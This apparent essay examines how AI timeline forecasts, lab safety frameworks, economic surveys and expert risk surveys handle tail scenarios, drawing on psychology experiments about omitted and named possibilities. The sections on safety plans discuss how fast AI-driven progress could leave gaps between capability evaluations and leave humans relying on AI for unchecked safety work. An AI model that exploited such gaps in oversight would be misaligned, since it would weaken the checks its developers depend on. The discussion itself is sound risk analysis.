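$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

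Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. This gives $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 10 months, it would arrive in early 2030. A critic can dispute any of the three numbers, and employee surveys and experiments provide some evidence about them. Nobody has comparable evidence about the chance of a war over Taiwan or an international treaty.

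But the formula has no input for those events, which matter to anyone planning for what will actually happen. A pension fund or a student choosing a career needs a date that allows for slowdowns. A commenter on the August update wanted a second group to publish matching policy forecasts, which would be a sensible division of labour. Someone would still need to combine the two forecasts, and the result would be no more reliable than the weaker one.

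### When the forecasters hope to be wrong

The condition that no one deliberately slows AI development became more important in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

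Suppose a reader accepts the second forecast but sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown big enough to prevent the predicted outcome. The unconditional probability is then three quarters of the conditional one, or about 26% to 49%, which is substantially lower but not negligible.

Lifland and colleagues want the condition to fail. They argue in the same post that companies aren't on track to make such AI safe, and that it is urgent to pause frontier development or at least slow it down. If they persuade enough people, the forecast could become one of Iklé's self-defeating prophecies. A pause wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was conditional on there being no pause. Critics could still easily cite the missed date as a failure, especially because the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition.

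The November update also gives reason to doubt the tails of the technical forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Model's most aggressive distribution had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 4% probability sometimes happen. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But the forecasters took the miss as a sign that the model was wrong and began looking for the reason.

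Until then, the evidence had mostly suggested that progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A reader who ignored the fast tail because of the slower pace would have had reason to reconsider in less than a year.

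### Safety plans that rely on gradual progress

A company that develops AI can't observe the systems it will build in two years, so its safety plan has to assume something about how they will differ from today's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The researchers judged AI progress so far to be consistent with this assumption.

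The plan depends on this assumption because it relies on learning from each generation of AI. Researchers test their safety methods on the current system, find where those methods fail and fix them before a much more capable system exists. If AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human work, researchers would lose that opportunity. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that such a jump would very probably bring a major problem they had not foreseen.

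The assumption concerns only how capabilities respond to inputs. It does not limit progress per year, and Shah and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. METR's November estimate is therefore compatible with the assumption, because Anthropic could be taking the same small steps as before, but faster.

Faster steps can still cause the same problem as bigger ones. Suppose a new generation of AI normally takes 12 months to develop, and a company needs 3 months to find and fix the safety problems in each one. If progress becomes 1.7 times faster, a generation takes about 7 months and the company still has time. If progress becomes 10 times faster, it takes about 5 weeks, and the next system is finished before anyone has fixed the current one. DeepMind's researchers saw this difficulty and suggested that AI systems might have to take over more of the safety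 work. That may succeed, but people would be relying on AI for safety when they have the least time to check its work.

Other companies have built a similar assumption into their testing schedules. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would fully assess a model once it had four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from further training. Checks at set intervals work well if a model can't go from clearly safe to clearly dangerous between two of them. Anthropic allowed for some error by aiming to detect dangerous abilities before a model fully had them, which protects against a moderate jump in ability but not a very large one.

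### Thresholds in place of probabilities

Companies' published frameworks for managing severe risks consist mostly of thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It described capability levels that could lead to such harm and the safeguards each would require, but did not estimate how likely the harm was.

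Companies have good reasons to base safety frameworks on capability thresholds. Staff can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but no test can establish whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 10%. The framework also specifies what to do when a model reaches a threshold, so the company can prepare for an unlikely event without first agreeing on its probability. This avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to policies based on guessed numbers.

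But a threshold can't replace a probability for an outsider deciding whether a company should be building the technology at all. That person needs to know how much risk remains if the company follows its own rules. Two companies could publish identical thresholds while one believed the remaining risk was 0.1% and the other 10%. In Jones's models, those two numbers can lead to completely different decisions.

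OpenAI did plan for a sudden jump in one area, AI self-improvement. Its highest threshold there covered a system able to fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent better than human research scientists. Another would be a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

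This is a plan for a discontinuity, and it is more specific than anything in the economic projections. Its weakness is that the second sign appears late. After four months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would have made 20 months of ordinary progress before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The plan therefore depends heavily on staff recognising the first sign in time and on the company being willing to stop based on that sign.

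## Surveys that ask the same people for both

In several recent surveys, the same respondents gave a central forecast and also said what they expected in extreme cases, so readers can see how much the central forecast leaves out. Companies' capability thresholds and most economic projections don't allow this comparison because they don't include probabilities.

### Economists on rapid AI progress

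*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the nearly 4,900 experts invited completed it, so the economists may not be typical of their profession. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to reduce this problem.

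Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. Under rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, forecast US growth under each one, and gave an unconditional growth forecast.

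| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | – |
| Median yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% range, 2045–2049 | not asked | not asked | 1.0% to 7.0% | 0.4% to 5.0% |

The unconditional forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% average for the five years to 2025. A reader couldn't tell from it that the economists gave a one-in-seven chance that AI would overtake people at most work by 2030.

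Taking that chance out of the forecast hardly changes it. If the rapid scenario has a 14% probability and brings growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, then growth $g$ in all other futures has to satisfy

$$0.14 \times 3.5 + 0.86\,g = 2.5, \quad \text{so } g \approx 2.34$$

An economist who assumed no rapid progress would therefore publish a forecast only about 0.16 percentage points lower. Most readers wouldn't notice the difference, but the forecast would leave out the scenario in which the economists thought growth could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

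This calculation is only an illustration. The formula works for means, but 2.5% and 3.5% are medians. The 14% is an average, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario 10%, which would reduce the shift to 0.11 points. The dates also differ, since the 14% is the chance of rapid progress by 2030 and the growth forecast is for the late 2040s. AI that reached the same level in 2035 would also affect growth in the 2040s, but the calculation doesn't remove that effect because those futures are still in the other 86%.

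Karger and colleagues did a more careful version for growth up to 2030, fitting a bell curve to each economist's answers and combining the curves. Leaving out the rapid scenario reduced the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by 9%, from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points. This supports economists who publish baselines, since most of their uncertainty about growth remains whichever AI scenario they assume. But the method is poorly suited to measuring extremes, because bell curves have thin tails and the researchers capped growth at 10% in the combined distribution, although some of the AI experts forecast much more.

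The rapid scenario matters more for jobs. The median economist expects 58.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% in February 2026. With rapid progress, the median falls to 55%, and the combined distribution gives about a one-in-seven chance of a figure below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of both. Someone planning a pension system might well want to know about that chance, which the median forecast of 58.3% doesn't show.

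Another group of economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. Their growth forecasts differed only in the tails, with the median 90th percentile rising from 4.0% to 5.0% and the median 10th percentile falling from 1.0% to 0.6%. Two groups can therefore agree on the central growth forecast while disagreeing considerably about the probability of the rapid scenario. Because the groups were made up differently, the results don't prove that economists changed their minds between the surveys.

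### How the survey recorded extinction

Karger and colleagues let respondents enter growth of −100%, with an explanation, if they thought the question might become invalid, "for example, if human economic activity ceases". But respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction would have no reason to enter −100%, because even their 10th percentile would describe a world with a working economy.

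The 5% would still lower their answers slightly. Suppose an economist who ignores extinction would give a 10th percentile of 1.0% and a median of 2.5%, on a bell curve. Including a 5% chance of extinction lowers the 10th percentile to about 0.6% and the median to about 2.4%. A reader would probably take this for mild pessimism about recessions.

Even if a third of the economists had entered −100% as their 10th percentile, the published figure could have looked normal, because it is the median of everyone's answers. A simple average would be too sensitive to extreme answers, because one central forecast of −100% among 64 economists would lower it by 1.6 percentage points. To catch typing errors, the researchers also asked experts to check any central growth forecast below −2% or above 30%. Experts could keep their answers, but the request may have discouraged a few sincere extreme forecasts.

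*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey it helped run, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk from AI, social collapse and war in their written explanations. In principle, the unconditional forecast also includes these possibilities, but nobody can recover their probabilities from the growth figures.

### Asking about catastrophe directly

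The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Respondents gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The unconditional figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models.

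| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |

For 2100, the median expert gave 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

In the slow scenario, the experts put the risk by 2030 at 1 in 1,250. Their unconditional figure is about 1 in 330, nearly four times as high. By 2050, the risk in the slow scenario is half the unconditional risk. Anyone who treats slow progress as the baseline, perhaps because it seems cautious, therefore leaves out much of the risk these experts see.

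By a rough calculation, the rapid scenario accounts for at least half of the risk, although the median expert in the panel's February wave gave it a 20% chance. Multiplying that 20% by the 1% risk in the rapid scenario gives 0.2%, which is two-thirds of the unconditional risk by 2030. By 2050, the rapid scenario contributes 1 of the 2 percentage points of unconditional risk.

This is only a guide, because medians from different questions don't have to fit together. Suppose three forecasters all think that slow progress carries no risk (the figures are invented):

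| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Forecaster C | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 2% |

Each forecaster's answers are consistent, but multiplying the median chance of rapid progress by the median risk given rapid progress gives 1%, half the median overall risk. Only the individual answers can show whether the people who expect rapid progress are also the ones who think it is dangerous.

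The panel's median forecast for democracy also suggests much less change than its tail forecast. The index the institute used currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then.

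A forecast that excludes catastrophes can still include a lot of harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. An economist who assumes there will be no catastrophe should probably still forecast serious AI accidents.

### When leaving out the response raises the risk

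Some of the panel's experts thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecast that rules out such a response will tend to be too high. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by asking experts to rate the same risks with and without new safeguards.

In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and may then revise their answers. Each expert rated the severity of the risks within their own expertise, dividing their probability for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The business-as-usual scenario includes no new safeguards aimed at AI, while in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario organisations and governments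 make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| Risks rated at 10% or more | 18 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The experts' estimate of the risk from dangerous capabilities is almost twice as high under business as usual as it is if people make a reasonable effort, so anyone who quotes only the business-as-usual column leaves out the lower estimate.

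Neither column is an unconditional forecast, because the experts didn't say how likely each scenario was, but readers can supply their own probabilities. Someone who gives new safeguards an even chance would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, halfway between the two figures. These figures are averages, so they are simpler to combine than the panel's medians. The median expert in the panel's ninth wave saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which is some evidence that governments will respond.

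The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards briefly, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing while another imagined a voluntary code. Asking for both ratings may also have encouraged experts to give a lower second rating. But every one of the 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm with the safeguards in place, so the experts weren't assuming that the safeguards would eliminate the danger.

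These percentages are much higher than the panel's 0.3% by 2030, mainly because the Delphi study sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm. It counts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy as "catastrophic", while the panel's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. In the panel's survey, a $100 billion loss is only a "major harm event". A headline comparing the two surveys' numbers would mislead readers even if it quoted both correctly.

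It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, which would give an 85% chance of at least one happening if each had a 10% chance. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The same causes could also lead to several kinds of harm at once. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way and describe their figures as expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

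### The 2022 tournament

Disagreement about the tails predates all of these surveys. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and disease to forecast the chances of disaster by 2100, and paid them for persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for disasters from any cause. The last row adds the figures for extinction caused by AI that were cited in the dispute over whether such numbers should guide policy.

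| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |

The two groups disagreed much more, in relative terms, about extinction than about catastrophe. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, so it is hard to attribute the gap to arguments one side hadn't heard. However, several participants later commented on the announcement that the written discussions were slow and tiring.

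Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who volunteer to spend months discussing the end of the world, and don't drop out, may think differently from their colleagues.

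The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change a 3% estimate considerably.

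Careful surveys can reduce some of these problems, but they can't establish which group is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had, but that doesn't show the experts are right about extinction.

Karger and colleagues will be able to check their respondents' growth forecasts against official statistics in 2030, but the catastrophe forecasts will be much harder to score. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, someone who put the risk at 0.08% will have given that outcome a 99.92% chance, and someone who put it at 1% will have given it 99%. The evidence would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01, which is too little to change anyone's mind.

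## Experiments on what people do with omitted possibilities

A forecaster who publishes only a baseline might hope that readers will add the missing scenarios themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people do this, mostly with students and everyday problems. They didn't test officials reading AI forecasts, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

### The car that won't start

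In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divided the delays among the causes on the diagram. One group saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches and "all other problems". Every group's instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

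Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share of the delays to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | People | Answer for "all other" | Answer if they had fully allowed for the missing branches | Share of the missing delays restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – | – |
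| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – | – |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Students shifted most of the missing share to the branches still on the diagram. With half the branches gone, for example, they blamed the battery for 43% of delays instead of 26%. A second study replicated these results. It also found, more relevantly to AI risk, that shortening the tree lowered people's estimates of how likely the car was to fail at all.

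Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics restored 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree restored 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part. A later study, *Ease of recall vs recalled evidence in judgment: experts vs laymen*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

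This is the closest test of whether readers restore what a baseline leaves out. The subjects were told their list was incomplete and given a place to put the remainder, but most restored less than half of it. Someone who reads that growth will be 3.1% usually has no "all other" row to fill in. The percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to AI forecasts, though. Flat batteries are common and familiar, and the missing branches accounted for 38% to 53% of the delays, whereas tail scenarios are rare and nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. Some readers might not think of one at all, while others who had just read an alarming article might give it too much probability.

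The right remedy also depends on why people fail to adjust for omissions. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If people don't think of the missing scenarios, a forecaster can help by listing them. If the problem is trust, the forecaster also needs to say that leaving a scenario out implies nothing about its probability. This trust can be reasonable, because a reader who knows that the forecasters are careful has some grounds for finding an omission reassuring.

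The table's fourth column treats the answers from the full tree as correct, but the researchers didn't compare them with records of why cars fail. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not how much each group erred. The full tree may have led people to overestimate the causes it named.

### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation that covers both errors. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is then

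$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Breaking a description into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, generally increases its support. Suppose a reader's support is 9 for "the next 20 years go roughly as expected" and 1 for "something extreme happens" (the numbers are invented). The reader would put the extreme outcome at 1/10, or 10%. If a questionnaire replaces "something extreme" with a world war, a deadly pandemic and an AI takeover, each with a support of 0.8, the total is 2.4 and the judged probability rises to 2.4/11.4, or 21%, although the reader has learned nothing about the world.

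Doctors also make the mistake of giving possibilities less weight when they aren't named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half were given a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors with the short list.

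Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. The four outcomes can't overlap, yet the answers add up to 164%. All four groups overestimated the frequency reported in the medical literature. This is stronger evidence than the fault tree experiment that naming an outcome can make people overestimate its probability, because the answers could be checked against published frequencies.

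The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay if asked about survival, and a 21% chance of dying if asked about death, for a total of 99%. A survey that asks separately about many AI disasters is therefore more prone to this inflation than one that asks whether any disaster will happen. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks may have been affected, which is another reason not to add its percentages together.

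One could object that the doctors were sensible, since a question about a disease suggests that someone considers it plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they could infer little from which question they were asked. The objection is stronger outside a laboratory, where forecasters choose which dangers to name. Slovic and colleagues recount how leading genetic engineers in the 1970s drew attention to remote risks from newly created organisms. The public first praised the scientists' sense of responsibility, then became alarmed, and the scientists soon regretted raising the subject.

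### The pull towards equal shares

The number of events a questioner lists can also change people's answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the listed events. They suggest that people start by giving every event the same chance, which they call an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

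A simplified formula shows how this could affect a rare event. Let $p$ be the probability that a person's knowledge supports, $n$ the number of listed events, and $w$ the weight the person gives to an equal split. The answer is

$$\frac{w}{n} + (1-w)\,p$$

If $p$ is 2% and $w$ is 10%, the person answers 6.8% when the list has only two rows, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", and 2.8% when catastrophe is one of ten rows. A yes-or-no question avoids the excess in the Tel Aviv answers, but it can still inflate a small probability.

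In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that changing only the wording of a question can change how likely people think an outcome is. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The wording mattered even when people had some relevant knowledge. After reading part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, people gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested more.

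In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman reran four of the five original studies with 603 Americans recruited online, and called the replication mostly successful. A larger test was needed because the Sunday and job-candidate studies had fewer than 100 participants each. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, a summary of the peer review, reports that one effect was consistent in size with the original, seven were in the same direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result as "mixed". The bias is probably real, but weaker than the first studies implied.

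How a question divides up the possibilities affects people's probability estimates even when they give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and the two bounds taken together still depended on the division.

### Whether a named danger changes a decision

Raising people's probability estimates is of little use if their decisions stay the same. Redelmeier and colleagues tested a decision with 148 medical students in Toronto. The students read about a woman with fever and headache who had long taken steroids for lupus, an immune disease. Half of the descriptions said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended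 a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

The evidence that wording affects choices is weaker. In one of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies, 23% of people chose the riskier of two options when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 11% did when it suggested more than two. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this result, so the effect on judgments has replicated better than the effect on choices.

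Other experiments suggest that people can write out a bad scenario and then ignore it. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues reported in 2000 that describing a pessimistic scenario for a task hardly changed people's predictions of when they would finish it. People rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than the optimistic ones, but they did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting how long someone else would need.

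An AI company could therefore put a tail scenario in an appendix to its safety plan and leave the plan unchanged, even if its own staff wrote the scenario. An outside reviewer might make better use of it. Both conclusions are uncertain, because finishing a task late is very different from a catastrophe. The medical students also had an obvious way to respond to the danger: ordering a scan. People asked only for a completion date had no comparable option, which may partly explain why the scenarios had so little effect on them.

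### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

In the Forecasting Research Institute's public surveys, the gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds is far larger than any of these wording effects. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, and they gave 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. It first showed them ten reference events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for the chance of extinction was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. By comparison, wording effects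 in the AI Impacts surveys moved dates by decades but left them on the same scale.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the staff hadn't spent much time on this effect when designing the tournament and were surprised by its size. The institute had changed both the format and the examples at once, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The median answer for extinction was close to the odds in one of the examples, a newborn becoming president, so the examples plausibly influenced the answers. One commenter proposed separating the two causes by asking for percentages after showing very rare events, and for 1-in-X odds after showing only common ones.

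An older experiment, which Slovic and colleagues also describe, shows why we can't conclude that percentages exaggerate extinction risk and that odds correct the exaggeration. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how deadly various conditions were. Some estimated deaths per 100,000 people affected. Others estimated how many people survived for each one who died, which is close to the 1-in-X format. The researchers then converted the answers to the same scale.

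| Condition | Deaths per 100,000, estimated directly | Deaths per 100,000, from survivors per death | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 26 | 1 |
| Asthma | 155 | 14 | 33 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 52 | 800 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 31 | 2,500 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 160 | 37,500 |

The survivors format produced the lower estimate for all 13 conditions in the full list. That made it more accurate for influenza and asthma but much less accurate for the deadliest conditions, including cancer, whose death rate it put more than 200 times too low. So odds give better answers than percentages if the true risk is very small and worse ones if it isn't, and people disagree about how large the true risk of extinction by AI is.

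The two medians, 5% and 1 in 15 million, show that most of the public has no settled view of the probability of extinction. A policymaker shouldn't use either as a measure of public concern without knowing how the question was asked.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Formats can also cause problems in surveys of specialists. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised two objections, and the institute accepted much of the criticism.

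The critic first complained that the panel had no option below "slow", even though the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the scenario that *best matched* reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that longer lists of scenarios make a survey more tiring and the answers worse. This is a fair defence of using three options, but the author also said the question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities, so readers shouldn't take the three scenarios as the full range. Partition dependence is another reason for caution, because a fourth option might have drawn answers away from the other three.

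The other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The critic compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a chance of winning well above 55%.

Two experts could both answer 23% while holding different beliefs. One might see a 23% chance of an AI breakthrough so obvious that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody would. The other might be certain of moderate progress that 23% of the panel would mistake for rapid. Only the first expert thinks a discontinuity is possible, but both answers affect the published average in the same way. Multiplying the 23% by the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress is valid only if the 23% is the probability of rapid progress.

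The author at first defended the format, partly because the institute can check the answer to a question about future votes and so reward accurate forecasters. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report. It now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI.

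## How forecasts that left out the tails have fared

Surveys show what people believe about unlikely events, but testing those beliefs requires outcomes. Economists can compare decades of forecasts with what happened. AI forecasters have only a few years of forecasts to check, and no one would survive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

### The recessions that economists missed

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with actual growth. It counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). The table shows how private economists' average forecast performed.

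| Date of forecast | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average error in recession years | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 5.9 points too high | 8 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 4.8 points too high | 18 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 2.0 points too high | 27 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 0.4 points too high | 33 |

IMF forecasters did about as badly, missing 147 of the 153 slumps in their forecasts from April of the year before. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a wider count by the economist Brigden, who found that the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of slumps even in the spring of the year they happened.

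Even a good central forecast would miss most recessions. Suppose every country has a 12% chance of a recession each year, and nobody can tell in advance which years will have one. Median growth is then positive every year, so an economist who publishes the median will miss all 153 recessions despite being right about the odds. The record therefore doesn't show that economists thought recessions were impossible.

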